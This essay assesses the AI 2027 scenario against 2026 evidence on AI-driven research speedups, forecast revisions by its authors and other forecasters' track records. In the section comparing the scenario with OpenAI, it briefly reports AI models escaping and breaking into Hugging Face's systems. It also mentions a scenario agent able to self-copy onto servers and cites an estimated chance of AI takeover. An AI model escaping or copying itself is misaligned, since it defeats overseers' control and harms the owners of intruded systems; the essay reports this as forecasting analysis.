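The authors considered 2027 the most likely single year for the scenario's events, but most of them expected those events to take somewhat longer. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, Scott Alexander suggested treating it as an "80th percentile fast scenario", which means about a four in five chance that events would move more slowly. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee, had moved his median from 2027 to 2028 before the scenario came out.

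AI 2027 is so specific that it will also get many details wrong. Eli Lifland, another co-author, recalled in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that they gave one of its guesses about the goals of future AIs perhaps a 10% or 20% chance of being right. A fairer test of the scenario is how quickly the world is moving along the path it describes.

### The speedup at each stage

The scenario gives each stage an "AI R&D progress multiplier". At 1.5x, OpenBrain makes as much algorithmic progress in a week as it would in a week and a half without AI. This includes the time that experiments take, so it is a stricter measure than how fast people write code. But it covers only better algorithms, which the authors thought made up about half of AI progress. The other half comes from more computing power, which keeps growing at its usual speed. If the multiplier is *m*, progress as a whole therefore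 speeds up to:

overall pace = ½ + ½ × *m*

The table applies this formula to the multipliers in the scenario's text, which Manuel reposted on the Effective Altruism Forum:

| Scenario date | Stage | Algorithmic progress | Progress as a whole |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2026 | Agent-1 automates routine coding | 1.5x | 1.25x |
| Late 2026 | OpenBrain improves Agent-1 | 2x | 1.5x |
| January 2027 | Agent-2 nearly matches the best research engineers | 3x | 2x |
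| March 2027 | Agent-3 is a superhuman coder | 4x | 2.5x |
| June 2027 | Copies of Agent-3 do most of the research | 10x | 5.5x |
| August 2027 | Superhuman AI researcher | 25x | 13x |
| September 2027 | 300,000 copies of Agent-4 do research | 50x | 25.5x |

AI 2027 includes bottlenecks. In the scenario, by March 2027 OpenBrain has the equivalent of 50,000 of the best human programmers working at 30 times normal speed, yet its algorithms improve only four times as fast. In June, people still contribute some research taste, and removing them would slow the research by half.

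March 2027 comes from METR's time horizons. The authors assumed that a superhuman coder needs an 80% horizon of a little over a year of human work. Starting from 30 minutes in spring 2025, a working year of 2,000 hours is 12 doublings away. They assumed that the first doubling would take four months and that each later one would take 15% less time than the one before. All 12 doublings then take:

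4 × (1 − 0.85¹²) ÷ 0.15 ≈ 23 months

AI 2027 assumes that the doublings get faster, which takes OpenBrain from April 2025 to a superhuman coder in March 2027. With a constant doubling time of four months, this would have taken four years instead of two, until spring 2029. About half of the predicted speed therefore comes from the assumption that the doublings get faster. AI 2027 gives reasons for it, including that AI would help with the research, but it was still a guess.

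The next step, from a superhuman coder to a superhuman researcher, is even more speculative. AI 2027 estimated that it would take people working without AI about 3.5 years, but only about four months if AI sped up the work by 5x at the start and 25x at the end. An error in either the 3.5 years or the multipliers would change the date considerably, and nobody could check either in April 2025.

### Where does OpenAI's intern fit?

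OpenAI's research intern most resembles Agent-1, the AI that OpenBrain uses throughout 2026. Agent-1 solves well-specified coding problems very quickly but is bad at even simple tasks that take a long time. Kokotajlo and colleagues compare it to "a scatterbrained employee who thrives under careful management", which would also fairly describe a system that does well-defined tasks under human direction.

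OpenAI's researchers work in a way that is closer to January 2027 in the scenario, when every OpenBrain researcher becomes the manager of a team of AIs. Most of OpenAI's researchers already run at least four agents at once. But these agents aren't as good as the scenario's Agent-2, which is almost as capable as the top human experts at research engineering. OpenAI's agents finish fewer than half of their two-to-four-hour tasks without help, and an expert engineer would be expected to finish more.

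AI's research taste seems to have improved, at least in part, sooner than AI 2027 predicted. In the scenario, Agent-2 has the research taste of a 25th-percentile scientist at OpenBrain. In autumn 2026, Claude Opus 5.5 designed better experiments than the best human expert in Jaffe and Sherburn's test, but the test didn't include choosing the problem, which models still do poorly.

The scenario also placed AI hacking too late. In January 2027, OpenBrain's safety team finds that Agent-2 might be able to break into servers and install copies of itself if it escaped. OpenAI's models had already escaped and broken into Hugging Face's systems by July 2026.

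OpenAI has about the right kind of intern at about the right time, but it clearly speeds up research less than the scenario predicted. The trade that OpenAI's researchers would accept for their agents implies that the agents multiply a team's labour by about 1.67. If labour and chips matter equally, the team's research goes only about 1.3x as fast (the square root of 1.67). In the scenario, OpenBrain's research already goes 1.5x as fast in early 2026.

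### How the authors graded themselves

The AI Futures Project first compared its scenario with reality in February 2026. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) estimated that its numerical measures were advancing at about 65% of the predicted pace, and judged most of the qualitative predictions to be on schedule.

| Measure | Scenario | Reality |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified, mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
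| Leading company worth $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Leading company's annualised revenue, 2025 | $18 billion | about $20 billion |
| Lead over the closest rival | 3–9 months | 0–2 months |

The 65% depends on how the predictions are averaged. Seven of the 15 were about computing power, which mostly grew on schedule. If every prediction counts equally, the mean is 75% and the median 84%. The 65% comes from averaging over categories instead, so that computing power doesn't dominate the result. This is sensible, because the main uncertainty is what AI companies can do with their chips.

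Such grades can depend heavily on which curve is used for comparison. AI 2027's original chart of its time-horizon forecast contained an error. Time horizons grew at 66% of the pace predicted by the curve on that chart, but at 104% of the pace of a typical curve from the model behind the forecast.

Research uplift got the worst grade. The newsletter Second Thoughts pointed out that uplift had reached only 17% of what AI 2027 predicted for that point, and that the overall 65% came mostly from measures such as benchmark scores and data centre construction, which don't directly show what AI can do in practice.

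The 17% is probably too harsh. One of the authors explained on the AI Futures Project's blog that they wrote the scenario before METR published its first trial, in which AI made developers slower. They therefore overestimated uplift in early 2025, and by late 2025 it had only reached about the level where they thought it had started. Suppose they had predicted a rise from 1.2x to 1.5x during 2025, and it really rose from 1.05x to 1.2x. Uplift would have grown half as much as they predicted, but measured from their starting point it wouldn't have grown at all. A low grade of this kind is evidence that the authors were wrong about 2025, but weaker evidence of how fast uplift was growing.

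In August, Lifland and colleagues raised the overall grade to between 70% and 90%, depending on the measures used and how they were averaged. Uplift was still far behind the other measures. One reason for the increase was revenue, which had passed the scenario's prediction, as one of the authors told Second Thoughts. But the authors had also removed some old predictions, including the benchmark scores for mid-2025. Scores on SWE-bench Verified had risen much more slowly than they predicted, so removing that prediction would have raised the grade by itself. Part of the increase since February may therefore come from the removal rather than from faster progress.

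They also found the scenario's early 2026 chapter, "Coding Automation", very accurate, but thought the mid-2026 chapter, "China Wakes Up", was less so. China doesn't seem to have merged its AI projects into one national effort. The scenario's biggest numerical error was in how much public attention AI would get.

None of these grades measures how reliably agents do real research. The scenario looks much too fast in how it has that reliability improving, even if Naam's comparison with OpenAI's internal horizons overstates the gap.

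### How could research be five months ahead?

In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* on 10 November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) combined METR's two main estimates for Anthropic in the same way as the earlier 1.7x calculation. They concluded that the resulting AI-attributable acceleration was five months ahead of the scenario. Mowshowitz also read METR's result as several months ahead.

The 1.7x refers to progress as a whole, whereas the scenario's multiplier refers to algorithms alone. Turning the earlier formula around gives the multiplier that would produce a given overall pace:

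*m* = 2 × overall pace − 1

An overall pace of 1.7x therefore requires a multiplier of 2.4x. OpenBrain's multiplier is 2x in late 2026 and 3x in January 2027, so it passes 2.4x around New Year. METR's estimate is for October 2026, so Anthropic would be two or three months ahead of OpenBrain.

That is less than the authors' five months. But METR measured Anthropic's finished models, which lag behind its research. If the lag was two or three months, Anthropic's research was already going 2.4x as fast in July or August, about five months before OpenBrain's reached that speed.

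Whether Anthropic is ahead at all depends on which estimate one believes. METR wouldn't be surprised by a total pace anywhere between 1.3x and 3x. Taking 80% of each increase, and ignoring the delay, gives the first and last rows of this table:

| AI-attributable acceleration | Multiplier needed | When OpenBrain has it | Anthropic in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.24x | 1.5x | early 2026 | about 8 months behind |
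| 1.3x | 1.6x | spring 2026 | about 6 months behind |
| 1.5x | 2x | late 2026 | roughly on schedule |
| 1.7x | 2.4x | around New Year 2027 | 2–3 months ahead |
| 2.6x | 4.2x | March 2027 | about 5 months ahead |

The comparison also depends on the assumption that algorithms account for half of progress. If they account for 70%, which would fit Kaplan's statement that they have been the main source of recent gains, a multiplier of only 2x produces a pace of 1.7x, and most of Anthropic's lead disappears.

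The August grades and the November claim are compatible overall, because the world could lag behind the scenario on benchmarks, reliability and public attention while being ahead on research acceleration. But they conflict on research acceleration itself. It was among the slowest measures in August, and it can't plausibly have gone from far behind to five months ahead in under three months.

The authors had switched to a different kind of evidence. In August they relied largely on surveys, METR's trials and the judgment of people such as Greenblatt, all of which concern how much faster people work. In November they worked backwards from how quickly Anthropic's models had improved, which implies a much larger uplift.

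Either one of these kinds of evidence is misleading or each is somewhat wrong. An acceleration from AI of around 1.5x would be a reasonable compromise and would put Anthropic almost exactly on schedule. The public scores suggest about 1.3x for OpenAI, which would put it roughly half a year behind.

### Why the authors' forecasts moved

The scenario is a fixed story from April 2025, so the authors use a separate computer model to update their forecasts. They have changed them several times since the end of 2025:

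| Update | Forecast | Main reason for the change |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Automated Coder in late 2029 (Kokotajlo) or early 2032 (Lifland) | AI seemed to give less help before coding was fully automated |
| April 2026 | Automated Coder in mid-2028 (Kokotajlo) or mid-2030 (Lifland) | time horizons grew faster |
| August 2026 | slightly earlier | new methods based on uplift and revenue |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher likely in 2027 | METR's report on Anthropic |

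The *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), usually called the AI Futures Model, simulates growth in computing power and improvements in software, and combines them into one quantity called effective compute. When effective compute reaches a certain level, the simulated company has an Automated Coder. AI also speeds up the research that improves software, so progress in the simulation can accelerate. The authors run the model many times with different plausible inputs to get a range of dates.

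This model put full coding automation three to five years later than the one behind the scenario. An important reason was its lower estimate of how much AI would speed up research before it could do all of the coding. If METR is right about Anthropic, this correction went too far, because Anthropic's research sped up greatly while people still wrote or supervised much of its code.

By April 2026, the forecasts had shifted towards earlier dates again. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) gave METR's revised tests and its results for newer models, including Claude Opus 4.6, as the main reasons. Kokotajlo cut his estimate of how long the time horizon takes to double from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland cut his to 4.5. Kokotajlo was also impressed enough by Opus 4.6 to lower the 80% horizon he thought an Automated Coder would need, from three years of work to one.

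The shorter doubling time probably mattered more. If the 80% horizon is one hour, a working year is 11 doublings away. Those doublings take 60 months at the old rate and 44 at the new one, a difference of 16 months. Lowering the requirement from three years to one removes 1.6 doublings, or about six months at the new rate. Kokotajlo's median moved by about a year and a half, somewhat less than the combined 22 months, but the full model doesn't simply extend a constant trend.

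The authors gave a little weight to the views of researchers at AI companies, some of whom still expected automated research sooner than the authors did. They reasoned that if nobody at these companies had expected an Automated Coder by 2029, that would have been good evidence that none would arrive by then. The argument is fair but limited, because people who expect AI to advance quickly are more likely to work at AI companies.

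In August, the authors stopped relying so heavily on time horizons. Nobody knows what horizon an Automated Coder would need, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. They added one method that extrapolates how much AI speeds up coding, and another that extrapolates the leading company's revenue to the level they think an Automated Coder would earn. That revenue has grown tenfold for every 15 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Revenue is easy to measure, but it also depends on prices and on how many chips a company sets aside for customers.

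Kokotajlo was struck that all three methods gave nearly the same date. The agreement is somewhat more impressive because he had guessed the inputs without working out what they would imply. But he chose the inputs for all three methods, and the authors acknowledged that they might have leaned towards their existing views without noticing.

They also made one change that slows AI progress in their forecasting model. A company now has to train a new AI model with a better algorithm before benefiting from it, whereas previously it benefited at once. This made very fast takeoffs less likely, but three months later they were predicting one.

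### The uplift extrapolation

Lifland and colleagues preferred the method based on coding uplift, which is simple enough to work by hand. It doesn't extrapolate uplift itself but uplift minus 1, the part that AI adds. At an uplift of 1x, AI adds nothing, so this quantity is 0. If it doubles every *d* months, the time until an Automated Coder is:

months = *d* × log₂((uplift needed − 1) ÷ (uplift today − 1))

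Kokotajlo's median estimates in August were an uplift of 2x, a doubling time of 5 months and an Automated Coder at 20x. Uplift minus 1 then has to grow from 1 to 19:

5 × log₂(19 ÷ 1) = 5 × 4.25 ≈ 21 months

Twenty-one months from mid-August 2026 is May 2028.

The 20x matters surprisingly little. The full model suggests 32x, which would delay the Automated Coder by less than four months. The current uplift and the doubling time make more difference:

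| Coding uplift in August 2026 | Doubling every 3.5 months | Every 5 months | Every 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.04x | March 2029 | spring 2030 | late 2031 |
| 1.7x | January 2028 | August 2028 | May 2029 |
| 2x | November 2027 | May 2028 | February 2029 |
| 4x | May 2027 | September 2027 | March 2028 |

The top row uses METR's result for new developers in its second trial, which Kokotajlo treated as something like a lower limit. The bottom row uses what Anthropic's staff reported.

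The doubling time is the weakest input. In Anthropic's surveys, uplift rose from 1.25x to 4x in seven months. Uplift minus 1 therefore rose 12-fold, from 0.25 to 3, doubling about every two months. The authors lengthened this to 3.5 months because Claude Mythos Preview, the model in the later survey, was above Anthropic's long-term trend. Kokotajlo chose 5 months out of respect for Lifland and Greenblatt, who thought growth was slower.

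Because the calculation subtracts 1 from uplift, a small error in the first survey can greatly change the estimated growth rate. If uplift really started at 1.1x, uplift minus 1 grew 30-fold and doubled about every six weeks. If it started at 1.5x, uplift minus 1 grew sixfold and took nearly twice as long to double. People who misjudge their own speed by half can't tell 1.1x from 1.5x. The authors argued that staff exaggeration wouldn't matter much unless it had grown over time, but when uplift is this close to 1, even a constant exaggeration can distort the growth rate.

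Uplift may also not grow exponentially. In the full model, growth speeds up as AI takes over the last coding tasks, because the remaining work no longer has to wait for people. But OpenAI's agents still fail at most of the work on serving code, and if a few kinds of coding stay this hard, uplift could level off well below 20x.

### The November revision

METR published its report on 5 November, and the authors revised their forecasts within five days. In August, even Kokotajlo, who expected the fastest progress, had given a 50% chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher before 2029. After the report, all the authors thought one would probably arrive in 2027. They also gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028.

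They had several ways of estimating the date of a Superhuman AI Researcher:

| Method | Result |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent rise in research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the growth in how much of Anthropic's research AI automates | late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in uplift per ECI point | July or December 2027 |
| Extend the uplift that staff report | mid-2028 |
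| Keep only the model's simulations that match 1.7x in November 2026 | February 2027 |

A simple model by Tom Davidson also gave a date in 2027, but only if software improvements alone can sustain an intelligence explosion.

The agreement between these methods is weaker evidence than it seems, because they rely largely on evidence about one company, Anthropic. METR's estimate of Anthropic's pace affects several rows, and other rows use Anthropic's own figures on automation and uplift. If Anthropic is unusual, or if something other than AI caused its speedup, most of the estimates would be wrong in the same direction.

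The February 2027 date comes from filtering the AI Futures Model's simulations. The filter leaves the model's inputs unchanged but discards every simulation in which AI didn't speed up progress by about 1.7x in November 2026. The remaining simulations tend to be ones in which everything goes fast. Also requiring a speedup of 1.2x in May 2026 makes the dates later, because a rise from 1.2x to 1.7x in six months is slower than the rise in most simulations that match only the November figure.

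One can extrapolate from those two points without the model. AI's addition to the pace grew from 0.2 to 0.7, doubling about every 3.3 months. OpenBrain's superhuman researcher corresponds to an overall pace of 13x, or an addition of 12. Getting from 0.7 to 12 takes 4.1 doublings, or a little under 14 months, which would be around the end of 2027. This calculation is crude, but it gives nearly the same date as several of the authors' methods.

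The answer depends mainly on how much to trust the 1.7x figure. Before METR's report, even Kokotajlo's version of the model gave less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress by that much in November. Such a surprising result could mean that either the model or the measurement was wrong.

The February date applies only if the 1.7x is correct, and METR's report may not be enough to make that likely. Suppose the chance of a figure this high really was 4% before the report, and that METR would report one 80% of the time if it was true and 10% of the time if it wasn't. In 1,000 such cases, there would be 32 correct reports and 96 mistaken ones, so the chance that the report was correct would be only 25%. If the 10% were 2%, the chance would be over 60%.

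The authors had other reasons to distrust their model, and their final forecasts didn't simply adopt the filtered result. But outsiders can't judge how often an assessment like this goes wrong, because so much of METR's evidence is redacted. The authors also wrote quickly because they thought the topic was urgent, and they warned that the modelling might contain errors. They couldn't confidently explain why their earlier model had been so far off.

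### Objections to the revision

nostalgebraist (2024), in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a running thread on LessWrong, later offered a different explanation for what METR saw. The speedup of 2024, which came with reasoning models, happened mainly at OpenAI. Anthropic's scores didn't speed up then, but they did in late 2025, by a similar factor. Perhaps Anthropic simply got the same benefit a year later.

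If this is right, AI's contribution could be close to zero, and Anthropic would be well behind the scenario. But OpenAI's public scores suggest a second speedup since autumn 2025, and reasoning shouldn't explain it, because OpenAI had already benefited from reasoning. The size of that second speedup is uncertain, so it weakens nostalgebraist's argument but doesn't refute it.

In *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) had at first largely endorsed METR's findings but became less comfortable with them. He thinks computing power for experiments is a likely cause of Anthropic's speedup, even if computing power for training doesn't explain it. A company can test many more ideas while keeping its training runs the same size.

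He also objects to the forecast of AI that can do all white-collar work. Going from a superhuman AI researcher to that kind of AI may require data from law offices, hospitals or factories, which a faster researcher can't produce by thinking. METR studied only AI research, so its report gives no reason to expect this step to be quick. This is a strong objection to the 35% to 65%, but it doesn't affect the forecast of a superhuman researcher.

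Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, accepts the direction of the revision but puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at under 50%, though "not so far under". He would be surprised, but not shocked, if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028. He also thinks many people were correcting an old mistake, since Anthropic and OpenAI had been describing this kind of progress for months. That may explain some of the revision, but the companies' statements were weaker evidence than METR's analysis, so it was reasonable to wait for the analysis.

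The case for a superhuman researcher in 2027 is strong enough to take seriously, but calling one "likely" seems too confident. The case depends on three plausible assumptions all being true: METR's central estimate is about right, AI caused most of the speedup, and the speedup will keep growing despite the shortage of chips for experiments.

### The comparison with March 2028

The revision reversed how the authors' forecasts compare with OpenAI's goal of an automated AI researcher by March 2028. In August, the forecast based on Kokotajlo's inputs was that an Automated Coder, which replaces only a company's programmers, would arrive in May 2028. That was two months after OpenAI's deadline, so OpenAI's goal looked optimistic. The authors now think a Superhuman AI Researcher, which could replace the scientists too, will probably arrive 3 to 15 months before the deadline.

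OpenAI's automated researcher doesn't have to be as good as a Superhuman AI Researcher, because people would still supervise it. The forecast is for the first company to build a Superhuman AI Researcher, which may not be OpenAI. But if Anthropic built one in late 2027 and OpenAI was a few months behind, OpenAI could still reach its own, easier goal roughly on time.

These dates all assume that nobody deliberately slows AI development much. A two-week pause like the one at OpenAI in July would hardly affect them. A six-month pause across the industry would move the forecast for a superhuman researcher from December 2027 to June 2028, after OpenAI's deadline. Lifland and colleagues are calling for such a pause, followed by an international agreement.

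## What had other forecasters expected?

Most forecasters outside the AI Futures Project expected AI to speed up research less, or later, than METR's findings at Anthropic suggest. They also underestimated benchmark scores and revenue. But their research forecasts may have been about right for OpenAI, where the evidence points to a much smaller speedup.

### A threefold speedup before 2029

In August 2025, METR (2025) published a pilot study with the Forecasting Research Institute. They questioned 8 people with experience in AI forecasting and 10 superforecasters, who have exceptional records of forecasting on general questions. The main question was about effective compute, which quadruples if a company doubles both its computing power and the efficiency of its algorithms.

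Participants estimated the chance that effective compute would grow by at least as large a factor in some two-year period before 2029 as it had in the six years from the start of 2018 to the start of 2024. That would be at least three times the earlier pace. The median expert gave it a 20% chance and the median superforecaster 8%.

The forecasters then had to suppose that AI did better than human researchers on open-ended projects lasting a month. The superforecasters' median rose to 18%, but the experts' hardly changed, at 20.5%. This is odd, because an AI that good would seem to make a threefold speedup much more likely. Perhaps the experts thought a shortage of chips would still hold research back, or that such an AI would arrive too late to matter before 2029. With only eight experts, the result could also be due to chance. Most of them did expect the speedup if a panel of experts agreed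 that AI could replace human researchers, though some superforecasters still doubted it.

The two groups disagreed much more about the consequences. For each of four extreme events, such as a COVID-scale disaster or world energy use doubling in a year, the experts' median forecast was over 18% and the superforecasters' was below 0.5%.

The threefold speedup may already be close. On Epoch AI's public index, the best score rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and has risen by nearly 22 a year since autumn 2025, which is 2.8 times as fast. The 8% forecast now looks too low, although the faster pace would have to last for two years. The index is also an imperfect substitute for the study's measure, in which a hypothetical panel of experts compares models by their economic value.

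However, METR asked about the pace of progress, not its cause, and much of the increase since early 2024 came with reasoning models. Both groups did expect that a speedup would most likely come from that kind of improvement, made in the training that follows a model's initial training on text.

### Aschenbrenner, Cotra and Greenblatt

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made a bolder forecast in his June 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*. He called it "strikingly plausible" that AI could do the work of an AI researcher or engineer by 2027. He extended the trends in computing power and algorithms, estimating that each contributed about half an order of magnitude a year, which is a factor of about 3.2 each, or 10 combined.

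The trends have roughly held up, but nobody can grade his conclusion before the end of 2027. Even then it will be hard to call him wrong, because "strikingly plausible" doesn't specify a probability. OpenAI's agents working alone still fail at most research tasks of a few hours, so they are a long way from doing a researcher's whole job. But his date is less extreme than it used to be, because OpenAI's deadline for an automated researcher is three months after the end of 2027, and Lifland and colleagues now expect a superhuman one before then.

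Ajeya Cotra made a narrower forecast on 14 January 2026, predicting that the best 50% time horizon on METR's software tasks would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. She gave a 20% chance that it would be below about 15 hours and a 20% chance that it would be above 40. The best model at the time had a horizon of about five hours. Extrapolating the trend since 2019 gave slightly less than 20 hours for the end of the year.

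By 5 March, Cotra thought her forecast was much too conservative. Claude Opus 4.6 had reached a time horizon of about 12 hours in February, and she no longer found it plausible that agents would still fail half of all 24-hour tasks after ten more months of progress. Agents had also completed a few very precisely specified projects, such as writing a C compiler, that would take a person weeks or months. Her new guess was over 100 hours. To go from 12 to 100 hours in ten months, the time horizon would have to double about every 100 days, slightly slower than METR's trend since 2024.

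Both numbers are hard to check because METR's tasks stopped giving reliable results at about 16 hours. Cotra's January forecast for the Epoch Capabilities Index is easier to check. She expected a best score of 169 at the end of 2026, and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174 in early November. At the old rate of 14 points a year, the five-point difference is about four months of progress. Her forecast was too low, but by much less than her revised time horizon suggests.

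According to Mowshowitz, Ryan Greenblatt expected AI to make research only 1.15 to 1.3 times as fast in 2026. This fits his estimate that AI makes research labour 1.7 times as productive. If chips matter as much as labour and algorithms account for half of AI progress, that estimate implies that AI progress overall is about 1.15 times as fast.

METR's central estimates imply an AI-attributable acceleration of 1.7x at Anthropic, far above Greenblatt's range. OpenAI's public scores suggest about 1.3x, at the top of his range. His forecast was therefore probably too low for Anthropic, the company that has sped up most, but may have been right for OpenAI. According to Mowshowitz, METR's team hadn't expected a substantial acceleration either. This makes it somewhat less likely that they interpreted the evidence from Anthropic to fit their existing beliefs.

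In April, in Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, Greenblatt raised his probability that AI research would be fully automated by the end of 2028 from around 15% to a bit below 30%. He also expected that by the end of 2026, AI would complete half of the software tasks that take a person years or even decades but need few new ideas and have results that are easy to check. Because he expected enormous software engineering gains on tasks of this kind, his forecast was consistent with predicting only a small gain in the pace of progress.

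### Who was right?

Almost everyone expected too little from AI over the 18 months to October 2026, according to Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. He had joined the Forecasting Research Institute's LEAP panel in August 2025, and he graded his own forecasts along with other people's:

| Question | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, end of 2026 | 32% (Todd, higher than most) | 94% by September 2026 |
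| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, end of 2026 | 23% (Todd, well above average) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| METR's 80% time horizon, end of 2026 | 3 hours (most forecasters) | 3 hours by April 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI, end of 2025 | 4% (most forecasters) | 5.7% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
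| AI solves a famous open problem in mathematics | about 2054 (median AI researcher) | September 2026 |

Superforecasters and the public were furthest off, and AI experts did better. The leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. Todd suggests that anyone who expected the leaders' six-month predictions to come true in six to 18 months would have done pretty well.

He blames his low forecasts on two mistakes. In early 2025, nobody knew whether the faster progress of 2024 would last, so he often guessed halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also misread small gains on hard benchmarks. A rise from 2% to 4% is a doubling, so it is equivalent to a rise from 10% to 20%, not from 10% to 12%. People who think in percentage points will tend to underestimate future gains on a benchmark when scores have only just begun to rise.

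The misses in the table aren't independent. Mathematics and programming both have answers that a computer can check, and companies learned to train models on such problems. Anyone who underestimated that method would have been wrong about several benchmarks. Forecasters weren't too cautious about everything, though. Todd's forecast of $225 billion in revenue for the frontier companies by the end of 2026 may turn out too high, and most forecasters correctly expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now.

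### Does the record carry over to research speed?

The pace of research, like GDP, depends on what people manage to do with a model and on whatever else is in short supply, so a model can do much better on tests without changing either very much. Models scored 94% on FrontierMath in September, but in October OpenAI's agents finished only 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help. Revenue is no better a guide to the pace of research, since it can grow when more law firms buy subscriptions.

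AI 2027 underestimated AI revenue but overestimated uplift in 2025. It predicted that the largest AI company would earn $38 billion a year by September 2026, when Anthropic was actually earning around $65 billion.

There are also hardly any graded forecasts of research speed. The question from METR and the Forecasting Research Institute stays open until 2029, and Greenblatt's forecast is among the few that can be compared with a measurement. His miss at Anthropic is some evidence that forecasters underestimate research speed too, but it is one forecast about one year. A good record on benchmarks is some reason to trust a forecaster about the next benchmark, but less reason to trust them about when AI will automate research.

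### OpenAI's goal as a forecast

OpenAI's goal of building a research intern by September 2026 was also a forecast, and the company judged that it came true on time. But OpenAI could influence the outcome. If the intern had been behind schedule in spring, the company could have moved staff and chips to it from other projects. Meeting the goal therefore shows that a rich company that badly wanted an intern could build one by then, but not that AI progressed as fast as OpenAI expected.

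Effort can't guarantee success, and no amount of money would have produced this intern in 2023. So OpenAI's leaders deserve some credit for realistically predicting what their models could do eleven months later.

The definition is a bigger problem, because a success is weak evidence of forecasting skill when the forecaster can choose the test afterwards. An outsider defining "intern" in October 2025 could fairly have required most researchers to use agents heavily, a test OpenAI would have passed easily. But it would have been just as fair to require agents to finish half of all day-long tasks without help. OpenAI would have failed that test, since its agents managed only 35% even of tasks of four to eight hours.

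Todd's rule of thumb is that company leaders' predictions take one to three times as long as stated to come true. When OpenAI restated its next goal, an automated researcher, in September 2026, it had 18 months left to reach it. By Todd's rule, the automated researcher would arrive between March 2028 and March 2031. The rule comes from predictions about the next six months, so it may not work well over longer periods. OpenAI could make its 2028 goal a much better forecast by publishing a test now and letting METR or someone else outside the company judge the result.

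### Who changed their minds after METR's report?

Earlier in 2026, Dwarkesh Patel would have said that superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. On 13 November, in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026), he wrote that he expected it by 2030 and possibly as early as 2027. He thought AI would be as good as the best human AI researchers within a couple of years.

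Besides METR's report, he cited OpenAI's September figures, in which the top tenth of researchers by usage went from using about $1,000 of AI a day in early summer to over $7,000 by the end of August. That increase shows how much researchers like their agents, but it doesn't show that better models arrive sooner.

His argument from mathematics is stronger. AI has become extremely good at settling well-defined questions, but there is little evidence that it can find deep new ones. Mathematicians care a lot about the difference because they want to understand their subject. An AI company mostly wants to know which recipe trains a better model, even if nobody understands why it works. Patel therefore thinks persistence and wide knowledge could achieve more in AI research than in mathematics. His example is the transformer, the design behind current language models. Sholto Douglas, an AI researcher,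 has told him that people could have invented it two years earlier.

But a computer can verify many proofs with little computation, while testing a new model design may require a large training run. Patel's comparison is therefore better evidence that AI will soon produce good ideas than that companies could test them all.

Paul Christiano gave an even more urgent forecast three days later, in Patel's interview *Paul Christiano* (2026). Christiano heads the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit, and had recently joined OpenAI's board, though he was speaking for himself. He put the chance of superintelligence within a year at about one in three if companies don't slow down. He also thought the risk of AI taking over within that year was closer to 10% than to 1%. That year ends about four months before OpenAI's deadline for an automated researcher that people would still supervise.

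Davidson now expects AI to automate research much sooner than he used to, but he is only moderately more confident that an intelligence explosion would follow. Some people doubt that AI caused Anthropic's speedup. Davidson replies that if researchers made faster progress without much more help from AI, then progress must have become easier, which is also a reason to expect more of it.

Tadepalli's explanation could resolve this dilemma. He suspects that extra chips for experiments are behind the speedup, and those would count as extra effort that doesn't come from AI. In a model by Greenblatt, doubling the growth rate of computing power for experiments speeds up progress by 1.24x with no additional help from AI. Tadepalli thinks it would be strange for a company not to add chips faster, because chips become more valuable when the people using them get more done.

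He also finds the uplift reported by Anthropic's staff implausible. By his calculation, if AI made every researcher seven times as fast, the company should prefer losing 98% of its researchers to losing its frontier models. OpenAI's survey gives a much lower figure. Its respondents compared frontier agents with GPT-5.2, a model from December 2025, and Tadepalli converts their answers into researchers working about 1.3 times as fast. This is lower than the 1.67x from a simple headcount because making a team faster achieves more than enlarging it by the same factor. He calculates that the 1.3x speedup would raise the overall pace by only 10% to 12%.

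Tadepalli expects the true uplift to be higher, and the survey leaves out whatever GPT-5.2 already contributed. Even so, his reading is a good reason not to apply Anthropic's numbers to OpenAI.

Tadepalli also cites Google as a reason for his doubts. Its newest Gemini models have caught up with its rivals' on public tests, even though its figures on research automation look more like OpenAI's than like METR's account of Anthropic. If help from AI were already decisive, Google should have fallen further behind. Tadepalli admits that Google may still be behind on unreleased models, and it also has enormous computing power.

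Some sceptics accept much of the evidence but draw a different conclusion. Lambert (2026), in *I expect rapid progress but not towards general superintelligence*, predicted that within a few years models would be better than any person at engineering for large clusters of chips. He thought this would make experiments far easier but wouldn't dramatically change the nature of the models. He hadn't seen METR's report when he wrote this on 9 October, but its finding of faster progress on well-specified tasks is roughly what he expected.

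Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, was still sceptical on 27 November after seeing the report. In Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), Erdil gave a 10% to 20% chance of a software intelligence explosion within three years, while Daniel Kokotajlo put it above 50%. Erdil's median date for full automation was 2040.

To move from 20% to 50%, Erdil would need evidence that is four times as likely if such an explosion is coming as if it isn't. METR's report alone probably isn't that strong, because a company could double its pace for a year and then run short of chips. The results in mathematics add some evidence, but they come from a field where work is easy to check. Erdil's 20% is therefore reasonable, and so is a somewhat higher estimate. He and Kokotajlo agreed that the gap between them matters less than it seems, since even a 20% chance is high enough that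 governments need a plan.
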